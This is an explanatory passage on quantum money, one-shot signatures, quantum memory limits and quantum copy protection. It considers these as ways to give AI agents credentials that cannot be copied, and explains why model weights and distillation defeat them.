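Stephen Wiesner had already used the idea around 1970 to design banknotes that nobody could forge. The bank stores quantum bits in each note, each in one of four states, and keeps a secret list of the states it chose. A forger who doesn't know the list disturbs the bits by measuring them. Even with the best possible method, the chance that both the original and the copy pass the bank's test is 3/4 for each bit. For a note with 100 bits, that chance is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

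A credential service could issue tokens of this kind, but only the service could check them. In 2012, Scott Aaronson and Paul Christiano proposed quantum money that anyone can check. In 2020, Ryan Amos, Marios Georgiou, Aggelos Kiayias and Mark Zhandry introduced one-shot signatures, which might suit agents better. The holder has a quantum key that can sign only one message, because signing uses it up. The signature is ordinary data, so the supplier could check it without quantum equipment.

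However, the agent's side would need a quantum memory, and quantum bits are very fragile. Lindemeer's credential has to last until December, but in 2021 a group at Tsinghua University estimated only that it could preserve a single quantum bit for more than an hour.

Better memories would protect the token but not the model that uses it, because the model's weights are still ordinary data that can be copied. Fifty copies of the model could share the one machine that holds the token, just as they could share a security chip.

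A developer could make the model itself impossible to copy only by storing the whole program in a quantum state that can be run but not duplicated. Aaronson proposed this kind of copy protection in 2009, and researchers have since shown in theory how to do it for some simple types of program. It can't protect a program whose behaviour someone can learn from its answers, and developers already train new language models to imitate the answers of existing ones.
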